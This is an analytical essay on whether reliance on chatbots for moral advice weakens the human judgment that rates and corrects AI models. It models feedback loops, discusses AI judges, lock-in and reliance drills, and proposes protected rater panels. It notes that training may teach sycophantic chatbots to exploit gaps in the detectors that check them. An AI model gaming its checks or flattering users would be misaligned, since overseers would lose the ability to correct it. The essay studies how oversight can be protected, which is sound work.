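Experts who test a model before release can influence it without scoring answers for training. They can delay its launch, or describe a fault so that the company can build a test for it. OpenAI relies partly on experienced model designers who spend a lot of time talking to each new model. This work gives them regular practice at judging models' answers, so a decline in independent moral judgment among ordinary users should affect them less than it affects raters.

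OpenAI describes these designers as people who have "internalized the Model Spec". That should make them good at spotting departures from the document, but it may also make them less likely to notice what it leaves out. An outside tester who has never read it might be better at noticing those omissions.

Public judgment also affects how much the experts' opinion counts. If users get worse at noticing moral faults, their ratings will contradict the experts more often, as they did with GPT-4o. A company that wants to please its customers will then have to overrule them more often to follow the experts. OpenAI says it is now prepared to do that.

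### Text that AI has already influenced

People can also pass an AI's moral views into later training without rating anything. Suppose Ruth posts the chatbot's advice on a forum for pharmacy staff, in her own words and under her own name. If a developer later collects the forum's posts for pretraining, hers would look like one more pharmacist's opinion. Anyone who publishes can influence training this way, even if their moral judgment has not atrophied, since Ruth could repeat the advice after a single conversation.

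Some evidence supports the first step. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model changed the opinions people expressed. They also cite research by Anderson and colleagues, and by Padmakumar and He, suggesting that AI assistance can make people's work more alike. None of these studies examines how training on such writing affects a later model.

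The effect on any one model is probably weak, because the later stages of training shape the moral views it acts on more than pretraining does. Developers can also leave out text they don't want, although they would struggle to recognise a chatbot's opinion that someone has reworded. The effect could still matter if repeated rounds of training made it larger.

### Can AI feedback replace human approval?

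If human raters are the weak point, a developer could rely on them less. Anthropic has trained models on written principles since 2023 and has Claude rank possible responses by its constitution. The company says the current constitution plays a more central role than earlier ones. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this sort of approach, because feedback from explicit rules or another model need not inherit raters' biases.

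An AI judge has some clear advantages over Ruth. It isn't friends with Owen, and it doesn't get tired. If a developer added a principle about affected people who aren't in the conversation, the judge could apply it to every comparison. It might also catch mistakes the same model makes when giving advice. Zhu and Lazar found that models covered more of the relevant moral points when they wrote a checklist than when they simply answered. A developer could therefore have the judge list everyone affected before it compares two answers.

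Developers can also correct for a known bias without replacing their raters. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. Similarly, in the table's last row, subtracting 0.41 from the reward of any answer that leaves out the patients would cancel the raters' preference for it. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect such omissions, which are a form of selective framing. Shapira and colleagues warn that even agreement is hard to detect when a chatbot expresses it through selective framing, and training may teach the chatbot to exploit whatever the detector misses.

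AI judges can also inherit human errors. The model OpenAI used to apply its Model Spec had been trained on human preference data, and the company says this probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. The rankings could also depend on which model OpenAI used as the judge. So even if a developer removes users' ratings from one stage of training, an AI judge may reintroduce preferences it learned from people earlier.

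AI judges also make mistakes. In the same project, OpenAI tried two ways of turning people's responses into changes to the Model Spec, one led by a researcher and the other fully automated. In one case, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. One example can't show how often such failures happen, but it resembles Ruth's case, in which the important fact was there but nobody had pointed out why it mattered. Kilov and colleagues also found that some models were worse than the public at identifying what mattered in unfamiliar cases.

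When an AI judge is wrong, it may also be wrong more consistently than people are. A thousand rankings from one model are more like one person's view recorded a thousand times than the views of a thousand people. If the judge overlooks the patients and picks the kinder answer in 95 percent of comparisons, the reward gap is −2.94, about seven times as large as the gap from human raters who pick that answer 60 percent of the time. AI feedback can remove the random errors of bored or careless raters while strengthening an error the judge makes consistently.

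If developers relied on AI feedback, the atrophy of ordinary users' moral judgment would threaten training less, but more would depend on the few people who write the principles and check the AI judge. Those people need a standard to check it against, and OpenAI says no objective standard exists for how its Model Spec applies to every answer, because the document leaves room for interpretation. A developer might therefore test its AI judge by how often it agrees with people, and a judge that overlooked the same patients as those people would pass the test.

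## Does the process feed on itself?

A missed error that reaches training can damage the next model without starting a cycle. Suppose Ruth's thumbs-up, along with thousands like it, teaches a new chatbot to leave absent third parties out of its answers slightly more often. If people use the new chatbot the same way they used the old one, the fault persists but doesn't grow. A cycle starts only if the new chatbot also makes people rely on it more or weakens their judgment. Its more pleasant answers might lead Ruth to bring it more of her dilemmas. She would then get less practice judging for herself and miss more omissions, and the model after that would be worse again.

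### How strong is the cycle?

Loop gain is the factor by which one pass around a feedback cycle multiplies a disturbance. It equals the strengths of the cycle's links multiplied together. A link has a strength of 0.3 if a 10 percent change at one end causes a 3 percent change at the other. The table uses invented strengths to follow a 10 percent rise in reliance, which might happen if a phone company put a chatbot on its home screen.

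| Link | Strength | Result of the 10 percent rise |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance weakens unaided judgment | 0.3 | Judgment falls by 3 percent |
| Weaker judgment lowers the detection rate | 0.8 | Detection falls by 2.4 percent |
| Lower detection leads to a worse model | 0.5 | Moral errors rise by 1.2 percent |
| The changed model attracts more reliance | 0.4 | Reliance rises by a further 0.48 percent |

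The gain is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.048. The second pass adds only 0.048 times as much as the first, and later passes add almost nothing. For any gain below 1, the passes add up to a simple formula:

Total effect = first disturbance / (1 − gain)

The cycle therefore raises the original 10 percent increase to about 10.5 percent, making the effect about 5 percent larger. With a gain of 0.9, the total effect would be ten times the original one. With a gain above 1, each pass would add more than the one before, and the effect would grow until something else stopped it.

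A high gain is hard to reach because the strengths of four links are multiplied together. For a gain of 0.9, they would have to average about 0.97. If moral judgment barely faded with disuse, so that the first link were 0.02 instead of 0.3, the gain would fall to about 0.003. A strong cycle would also be slow. With a gain of 0.9, the cycle would take seven passes to reach half its final effect, and each pass would require a new model and enough time for people's judgment to change.

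Over-reliance can raise the gain, however. If it adds a direct link of 0.6 between reliance and missed errors, the total strength from reliance to missed errors is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.84. The gain is then 0.168, and the cycle adds about 20 percent, most of it from over-reliance.

No one has measured these strengths for moral judgment. The last link could even be negative, because people might notice that the advice had got worse and use it less. If its strength were −0.4, the gain would be −0.048, and the cycle would reduce the initial disturbance by about 5 percent.

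### Does a changed model attract more reliance?

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the last link with a three-week experiment on 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot, one that questioned their views, a neutral one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day.

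Cheng and colleagues then counted the oracle requests among the 95,405 messages that 1,015 participants had sent. Such requests made up 5.4 percent of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5 percent to the challenging one, and 4.4 percent to the neutral one. Oracle requests were therefore about a quarter more common when the chatbot took sides, whether for or against the user. Perhaps people who see a chatbot give opinions learn that they can ask it for more.

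People with the sycophantic chatbot increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others, while people with the challenging one increasingly asked it to evaluate, which is the role closest to giving moral verdicts. This doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that flattery drives the cycle. A franker chatbot might give better moral advice and still lead people to ask it for more verdicts.

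Over the three weeks, the share of oracle requests rose significantly with the sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.03) but not with the challenging one (p = 0.06) or the neutral one (p = 0.19). These separate tests do not show that the trends differed. Participants also had to keep talking to their chatbot, so the logs are evidence of how they worded their requests but not of how often they would have chosen to ask.

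Ibrahim and colleagues asked about that choice directly. People generally still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the study. It seemed to come mainly from feeling understood rather than from feeling more certain.

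So a chatbot's behaviour can increase reliance, though the effects were small even with chatbots the researchers had deliberately made one-sided. An ordinary update would probably change a chatbot's behaviour less.

The experiments give less support to the idea that a changed chatbot weakens judgment. Using the sycophantic chatbot for three weeks had no detectable effect on intellectual humility. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with it about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These were self-reports and short-term measures, so they could have missed a slow decline.

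For the process to feed on itself, training must also make chatbots more like the ones people come to rely on. Cheng and colleagues think this is happening. They suggest that developers train models to be immediately helpful, that these models give verdicts, and that users' approval of the verdicts encourages more of them. In one test, 200 people compared answers that supplied a judgment with answers designed to help them reach their own. They preferred the first kind overall, but chose the second when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. A developer who collected only the overall preference would train its chatbot to invite oracle use.

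That is a plausible account of growing reliance, but the test did not measure whether people preferred wrong verdicts. The three-week study also gave its chatbots different instructions rather than training them on users' approval. Each study covers part of the cycle, and nobody has followed one group of people and one series of models through all of it.

### How a small bias can grow

An older experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), came closer to a full pass through the feedback loop, but with a much simpler judgment. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition system trained on these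 answers chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

They then showed new sets of faces to 50 other people, who gave an answer, saw the system's answer and could change their own. Before working with the system, these people had chosen "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. While working with it, they chose it in 56.3 percent of their first answers, rising to 61.4 percent in the final block. They gave these first answers before seeing the system's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it.

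The average bias in the second group was about 6 percentage points, twice the 3 points in the first group. If another system trained on the second group's answers had passed on its bias in the same way, the bias would have roughly doubled again. But Glickman and Sharot stopped before retraining, so they did not test this. They also did not establish how long the bias lasts.

The bias grew partly because people's answers were inconsistent. A system trained on correct answers, with 3 percent of them switched to "more sad", reproduced a bias of 3 points. When the researchers trained another on random answers with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time. The random answers gave it nothing else to learn, so it could do best by always giving the more common answer. Moral training data may carry a similar risk, since people often disagree about hard cases.

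People did not amplify the bias in this way. When the researchers replaced the system with people who had seen the first group's answers, those people chose "more sad" 55 percent of the time. The group that then worked with them showed no significant change from its own baseline. Participants were about three times as likely to change an answer when an AI disagreed with them as when another person did.

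The same kind of learning can improve judgment. In another task, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's. So a chatbot that regularly mentioned absent third parties might teach Ruth to think of them. But people judging faces or dots aren't protecting a friend or defending strong views, so their judgments may shift more easily than moral judgments do.

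### Can an error become permanent?

A cycle could also entrench a mistaken view across a whole population. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) show how this could happen even if everyone still observes the world as well as before. They attribute it to double counting. Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that a short gap in a fridge log is harmless, and the developer trains the next version on conversations like hers. The new version agrees with her, and she takes this as a second opinion, although it is partly based on her own.

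In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps making observations that are right on average but contain random errors. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result, which each user then combines with her own observations. The outcome depends on this product:

Gain = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Here λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if the gain is 1 or less, but they never do if it is more than 1. In simulations, the group's beliefs converged on the truth with a gain of 0.9 and on a false value every time with a gain of 1.1.

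This happens because new observations accumulate steadily, while recycled evidence grows exponentially. Above the threshold, chance errors in the earliest observations are counted repeatedly until later observations hardly matter. The threshold doesn't depend on how accurately people observe, so better judgment would make the early errors smaller but not prevent lock-in. Good judges could prevent it only by giving the AI's opinion less weight.

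Qiu and colleagues call their condition for lock-in relatively weak, because with 100 users both weights only need to exceed 0.1. But this depends on how the AI counts agreement. If it counted all 100 users together as one user's worth of evidence, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the gain would equal λ₂, so lock-in would happen only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to discount each opinion more as a group gets larger. The users in their model also never talk to each other, and nobody checks the AI against an outside source.

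They next simulated the process in words. A hundred copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four contested topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert that read all their opinions and sent back a summary. Over many rounds, the group's opinions converged near one extreme on every topic. But the simulated people only consulted the expert, while real people also get new information and argue with their friends. The simulated people also all ran on the same model, so they may have converged more readily than real people would.

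Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured how varied users' messages were on morality, politics and religion, expecting variety to fall as people's views became locked in. Over the period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the site switched to a newer version of either model, which happened three times in the data they could test, the trend in variety turned downwards.

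That timing is suggestive, because most other influences on users would change gradually. But a new version might also have been better at certain tasks, which would change what people used it for. When the team followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for other factors, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops happened and call the evidence preliminary. A drop in variety also doesn't show that people's moral views got worse, since variety also falls when people give up a cruel opinion.

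### A cycle that undoes itself

Feedback can also destroy the demand that sustains it. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, imagine people who deal with strangers through AI agents. Some are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if the other side will. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. A person can choose a "moral" AI that always cooperates or an unconstrained one that lets her cheat, and the other side can see her choice.

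In their numerical example, two people who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other person gets 0. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 points when both sides cooperate. Without AI, they cooperate only if they expect at least half of strangers to do the same. If they make up only 30 percent of the population, they cheat like everyone else, and everyone gets 1 point.

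The moral AI lets some conditional cooperators show that they will cooperate. By Ao and Wu's formulas, 16 percent of the population would adopt it, and other conditional cooperators would then cooperate with them. But selfish people can cheat anyone whose AI cannot cheat back. Selfish people would average 1.64 points, compared with 1.10 for conditional cooperators, not counting the cooperators' extra satisfaction.

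Ao and Wu assume that types with higher material payoffs become more common over time. Conditional cooperators earn less than the other type when the moral AI is in use, so their share falls from 30 percent towards one in six. At that point nobody adopts the AI any more, and everyone cheats again. Without the AI, both types would have kept earning the same amount, and the share would have stayed at 30 percent.

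Ao and Wu stress that individuals in this model keep their preferences and that only the mix of types changes. Nobody loses any skill at moral judgment, so their paper is not evidence of atrophy, and it has no data on whether real populations change this way. It does show that a cycle can begin by increasing the use of an AI and end by eliminating it.

The damage remains after the cycle ends, however, because the lost cooperators do not come back. Something similar could happen with moral advice. If chatbots' advice became so bad that people stopped consulting them, anyone who had not acquired moral judgment would still have to learn it.

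The result also depends on whether people can avoid being exploited. When Ao and Wu let people refuse to deal with strangers who use the unconstrained AI, one possible outcome is that everyone adopts the moral AI and both types do equally well. Other outcomes still favour selfish people, so a right to refuse can prevent the decline but won't always do so.

### What could dampen the cycle?

When an AI's failures are visible, people have a reason to trust it less. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent AI-written messages and regretted it, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Someone with that experience may write the next message herself. Such experiences weaken the link between a worse model and greater reliance, and could reverse it.

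But if a developer fixes the faults that embarrass users and leaves the ones nobody notices, trust in the chatbot may rise while errors like the one about the vaccine patients remain. People can also misjudge how a system has affected them. In the experiment with moving dots, participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

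Competing models could help if they make different mistakes, since conflicting answers leave the user to decide. Competition can also make matters worse, because people may choose the model that flatters them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. Afterward, 54.6 percent said they would most want to continue talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

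Even giving every user a separate chatbot would not necessarily prevent lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalising a model replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. A mistake would then be less likely to spread to everyone, but each user could still hear her own opinion repeated back.

People who don't use AI for moral advice can supply judgments that it hasn't influenced. Suppose they provide 40 percent of the judgments that shape training, and the cycle works only through the other 60 percent. A gain of 0.9 would fall to 0.54, and the total effect would be about twice the first disturbance instead of ten times. This dampening happens only if their judgments reach the developer, and people who don't use a chatbot don't give it user feedback. They can still have an influence as paid raters, voters or friends of users.

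Moral criticism from outside the cycle works similarly. If a newspaper reported that chatbots keep excusing people who fake safety records, or a patients' group complained, the developer would have evidence that did not come from satisfied users. On a smaller scale, Ruth's sister might ask what happened to the vaccines.

But the cycle may weaken this kind of criticism. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then thought about discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. Both effects were small. In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with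 the neutral one, but they spent about as much time with other people, so their friends and families still had the chance to disagree with them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues, more broadly, that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human work and participation. As AI replaces people, that need shrinks, and losses of influence in one area can cause losses in another, for example when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to shape policy. The argument about moral judgment is narrower, because people still rate and criticise AI, but with less independent judgment. The two processes could reinforce each other if the press, the courts and other outside critics came to depend on the AI systems they were supposed to criticise. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual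 scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The cycle in moral judgment doesn't need that assumption, since a chatbot could become more agreeable, and people could rely on it more, without it becoming more capable.

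## What could keep human correction independent of the AI?

Most proposals for protecting human correction address a single part of the process. Some change what a chatbot tells users like Ruth, while others protect the people who review its answers or change what the developer rewards. Researchers have tested only a few of these ideas, and seldom on moral questions.

### Advisers that leave the verdict to the user

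A chatbot could have listed the people Ruth's decision would affect, including the patients, and asked her what she owed each of them. She would then have had to weigh the reasons herself. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of making language models answer more like this.

Models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone. In another version, the model first had to choose whether the user wanted to do that, get a fast answer or gain lasting understanding. Three commercial models chose a fast answer for 49 to 58 percent of prompts, compared with 0 to 8 percent for four small open models.

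The other way was to retrain the four small models by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. In each of the team's 6,821 examples, the preferred answer was a rewrite that left more of the judgment to the user. The retraining worked about as well as the prompts.

These results show that developers can make a model give fewer verdicts, but not that users benefit. An AI judge classified which answers counted as verdicts. Another model scored the answers for quality and gave the lowest scores to the models whose verdicts had fallen the most. Cheng and colleagues have not yet tested whether such answers lead people to ask for fewer verdicts over time, and they did not measure anyone's unaided judgment.

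Their preference test suggests that users might rate such answers only slightly lower. People chose the retrained models' answers 46 percent of the time by default, and 53 percent of the time when asked to imagine wanting to reason for themselves. The 53 percent result is fragile (p = 0.048), partly because the test appears to treat one person's ten choices as if ten people had made them.

Landes and colleagues want advisers to inspire thought rather than act as authorities, and they think much depends on how users regard the adviser. In another version of their statistics example, a colleague who always jokes about Sonja's work asks whether she ran the right tests, and she laughs and forgets it. When a colleague with statistical training asks the same question, she goes back and checks. A moral adviser needs enough standing for people to take its questions seriously, but not so much that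 they simply do what it seems to recommend. Landes and colleagues admit that this goes against the usual practice of building assistants that make choices easier.

They also support iSAGE, a proposal by Alberto Giubilini and colleagues for a language model that learns from a user's past views and decisions. It would help Ruth see whether her choices fit her values. The record of her past views might also reveal that her values have shifted, for example if two years ago she would have put the patients first. But if a chatbot had already influenced what she wrote then, the record would contain that influence.

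Some evidence suggests that AI can support moral reasoning while people are using it. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussed moral questions with a supportive AI teammate, a contrarian one or none. People with the supportive teammate scored 0.86 on a measure of how well they backed their claims with reasons, compared with 0.76 for people without AI (p = 0.028). The contrarian teammate made no detectable difference. These scores come from discussions that included the AI, so they don't show that anyone would reason better alone afterwards.

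Asking people questions doesn't guarantee that they will think for themselves. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, found that reflective questions prompted people to examine an AI's suggestions more critically, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Questions can also steer people. When Teng and colleagues wanted their chatbot to make people judge an event more harshly, they told it to raise serious considerations "through questions and comparisons". A user of such a chatbot might feel she had reached the conclusion herself.

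People can also change how they use a chatbot without waiting for a new design. After seeing the analysis of their own chat histories, 19 of the 52 donors in the study by Cheng and colleagues said they intended to rely less on AI for judgments and decisions. The team did not check whether they did.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Ruth could write down her own verdict, with reasons, before she opens the chatbot. This gives her practice and something to compare with the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers use the same comparison to measure reliance, by checking whether a person changes her first decision after receiving advice. If her first decision already matched the advice, they can't tell whether she relied on it.

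*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers indirect evidence that hiding the AI's answer from people helps. It examined 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had answered correctly, but not meaningfully more accurate on the others. This difference did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. Because these people did a different task, the comparison doesn't test whether it helps to judge a question before seeing the AI's answer.

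People may abandon a verdict even after writing it down. The participants in Wolff's last study decided first, and many still changed their minds when the advice disagreed. Earlier advice can also influence the verdict itself. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged each set of faces before seeing the system's answer, yet their first answers gradually took on the system's bias. Ruth would write her note before seeing tonight's answer, but the hundreds of answers she had already read would still influence it.

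The main drawback of asking users for their own view before giving an answer is the effort, which many people use a chatbot to avoid. Cheng and colleagues recommend adding friction, and cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that designs that force people to think can reduce over-reliance on AI. But a user who has to enter a view may just type "not sure".

### Keeping raters' judgments their own

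A company can require paid raters to think through a case before they see the chatbot's answers, which few users would do voluntarily. It could show a rater Ruth's message and reveal the answers only after the rater has listed everyone the decision affects. This protects the rater's judgment only if the rater doesn't paste the message into a chatbot first.

Studies of online surveys suggest that some raters would use AI. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin flagged people who repeatedly moved text in and out of the survey or who admitted using AI. These were 8 percent of the people who took the basic survey on Prolific, and 83.7 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website that pays people for small online tasks. None of the 150 Prolific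 participants admitted using AI, so a company can't find out whether its raters use AI just by asking them.

These people were not rating chatbot answers, and some may have used AI only to polish their wording. Still, the flagged answers were more alike in meaning than the others, which is worrying because shared mistakes can reverse a training signal.

Attempts to stop people from using AI had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them for suspected use, but the drop from four people to none could easily be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29.4 percent of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

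*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes stricter safeguards against AI use by people labelling posts about well-being. The researchers banned AI, blocked known AI agents that can operate a web browser, and excluded labels from people who had copied the text of the post. Checking for copying suits rating work because a rater who consults a chatbot may copy the post into it, but she enters her answer with a click, which leaves no pasting to detect. She could still avoid the check by photographing the screen with her phone.

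Researchers who pay online workers for written answers often don't check whether AI wrote them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 such researchers said they had seen AI-written answers, but only five of those 44 had used automated detection tools. None of these tools is reliable in every setting.

None of these checks covers what raters do at home. A rater may follow every rule at work even though she has spent two years taking her own dilemmas to a chatbot. A company could therefore send some comparisons to a panel of people who rarely ask AI for advice, and track whether their choices drift from other raters'. It would be hard to make this panel representative. In ThoughtTrace, one of the collections that Cheng and colleagues studied, men and people under 34 made more oracle requests, so a panel chosen only for low use would probably include too many women and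 older people. The company could balance age and sex, but a 20-year-old who avoids AI may also differ from other 20-year-olds in her moral views.

Auditors and ethics reviewers need practice more than isolation. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes three-hour training sessions in which small groups look for ethical problems in realistic AI projects and decide which are most serious. Participants get a deliberately incomplete checklist, so they have to think beyond it. This exercises the ability to notice what a case involves, the ability that failed in Ruth's case. To find out whether the training makes reviewers better at catching errors, a company would have to test them on answers it knows are wrong.

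### Planting errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly adding mistakes to AI output to see whether its users notice. Many companies already test their staff similarly with fake scam emails. In the paper's main example, doctors use AI to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a small medical error. The system would stop doctors from sending emails during the drill, so no patient would receive the mistake.

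At that rate, a doctor who sent 50 emails a day would see about one planted error a month. That is too few to measure one doctor's detection rate, though a hospital could pool results across doctors. Doctors who know about the drills may also become anxious, start rejecting good drafts or switch to AI tools that the hospital doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose of each drill afterwards. They outline a trial with about 150 medical students but present no results.

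To plant errors in moral advice, researchers could take sound answers and remove an affected party or make the advice contradict itself.

Suppose a fixed panel has 200 members, half of whom regularly take moral advice from AI. The panel is tested on 300 answers, divided into five sets that each contain 20 answers with planted errors and 40 sound ones. Each year, every member reads one set in a supervised session without AI and marks the answers they object to. The sets rotate so that nobody sees the same one twice in five years, but the panel as a whole reads all 300 answers every year. An unusually hard set therefore can't create a false decline in the panel's results.

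In the first year, the panel objects to 70 percent of the wrong answers. Individual scores will vary a good deal from year to year, mostly by luck. If these changes have a standard deviation of 18 points, the average change has a standard error of

18 / √200 ≈ 1.3 points

The researchers could take action whenever the average is at least 3 points below its first-year level. If detection had not changed, the chance of a false alarm would be about 1 percent each year. A real fall of 5 points would trigger action about 94 percent of the time. Such a fall would raise the share of missed errors from 30 to 35 percent, so a sixth more errors would get through. Comparing each year with the first also exposes slow decline. If detection fell by 1 point a year, no single year's drop would look alarming, but the total drop would probably reach 3 points within four years.

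How the panel judges sound answers would help explain a decline in detection. The table shows two ways detection could fall to 64 percent, again using d′ to measure sensitivity.

| Panel's result | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to sound answers | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| Later, less able to tell them apart | 64% | 10% | 1.64 |
| Later, slower to object | 64% | 7% | 1.81 |

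If sensitivity had fallen, the developer could give users' ratings of moral advice less weight while the researchers checked whether the panel had lost ability or just stopped reading carefully. If people had only become slower to object, reminding them that some answers were wrong might be enough. Comparing the two halves of the panel would give some evidence of whether AI advice was responsible, but with 100 people in each half, a gap of less than about 5 points could be due to chance.

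At two minutes an answer and $20 an hour, the panel's pay would be $8,000 a year, which is trivial for a large developer. Writing good errors and keeping them secret would be harder. Panel members might also get better at the test with practice, which could hide a decline in everyone else, so the researchers should test some newcomers each year. Even then, the researchers can plant only errors they recognise. If they and the panel both overlooked the same kind of error, the detection rate could stay at 70 percent while a serious fault went unnoticed.

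### What developers reward

Protecting reviewers achieves little if the developer rewards something else. The preference study by Cheng and colleagues shows how much could depend on the question a developer asks. Under the idealised training formula from earlier, with β = 3, a chatbot that starts out leaving the judgment to the user half the time would do so 38 percent of the time if trained on what people simply preferred, but 59 percent if trained on what they chose when they wanted to reason for themselves.

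A developer could also ask users about advice later, when they have seen how it turned out. OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But Ruth may never hear what happened to the patients, and if her values have shifted, she may like the advice even more after a year. A better follow-up would show her a consideration the answer left out, then ask whether she still agreed with the answer. This method also needs independent reviewers, because someone would have to find that consideration.

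Satisfaction also doesn't show independence, since a user could be happy for decades with a chatbot that did all her moral thinking. Cheng and colleagues complain that developers don't meaningfully separate requests that need immediate help from those where holding back would help the user think. Anthropic says it wants people to correct its models' values, which is a reason to protect people's judgment even when they would prefer a quick verdict. But written commitments can fail in practice, as OpenAI's guidance against sycophancy did with GPT-4o. A commitment to users' independence would be more convincing if the developer published a measure of it, such as how often its chatbot gives a moral verdict without reasons.

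### Does independence waste good advice?

If an AI gives better moral advice than people can work out themselves, making them think first could do harm. Suppose a chatbot is right about 95 percent of everyday moral questions and people on their own are right about 85 percent. If 1,000 people each made one decision alone, they would make 100 more wrong decisions than if they had followed the chatbot, and many of those would hurt other people. Some users also need an answer quickly. A woman wondering whether she is wrong to take her children away from a violent partner tonight should not have to answer a series of Socratic questions first.

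One reply is that correction doesn't require everyone to be independent, because a small protected group could keep judging without the AI's advice while most people took it. Its members wouldn't need to be exceptionally perceptive. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of noticing a particular omission, independently of the others, a group of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including someone who noticed it.

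The developer would still have to recognise that person's objection as valid. In a group of 200, about ten people would notice the omission, but if members wrongly object to 10 percent of sound answers, about 20 would object to any given sound answer. If the developer only counted objections, the faulty answer would therefore look no worse than the rest. Members would have to explain their objections, and someone at the company would have to read the explanations and see that the ten people who mentioned the patients had raised a valid objection.

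People who disagree with the group also need a way to challenge it, because a small group can share a blind spot. Its members will also eventually retire, and the company might struggle to find anyone to replace them if most young people had taken their dilemmas to a chatbot since school. So even a small protected group depends on enough people outside it learning to judge for themselves.
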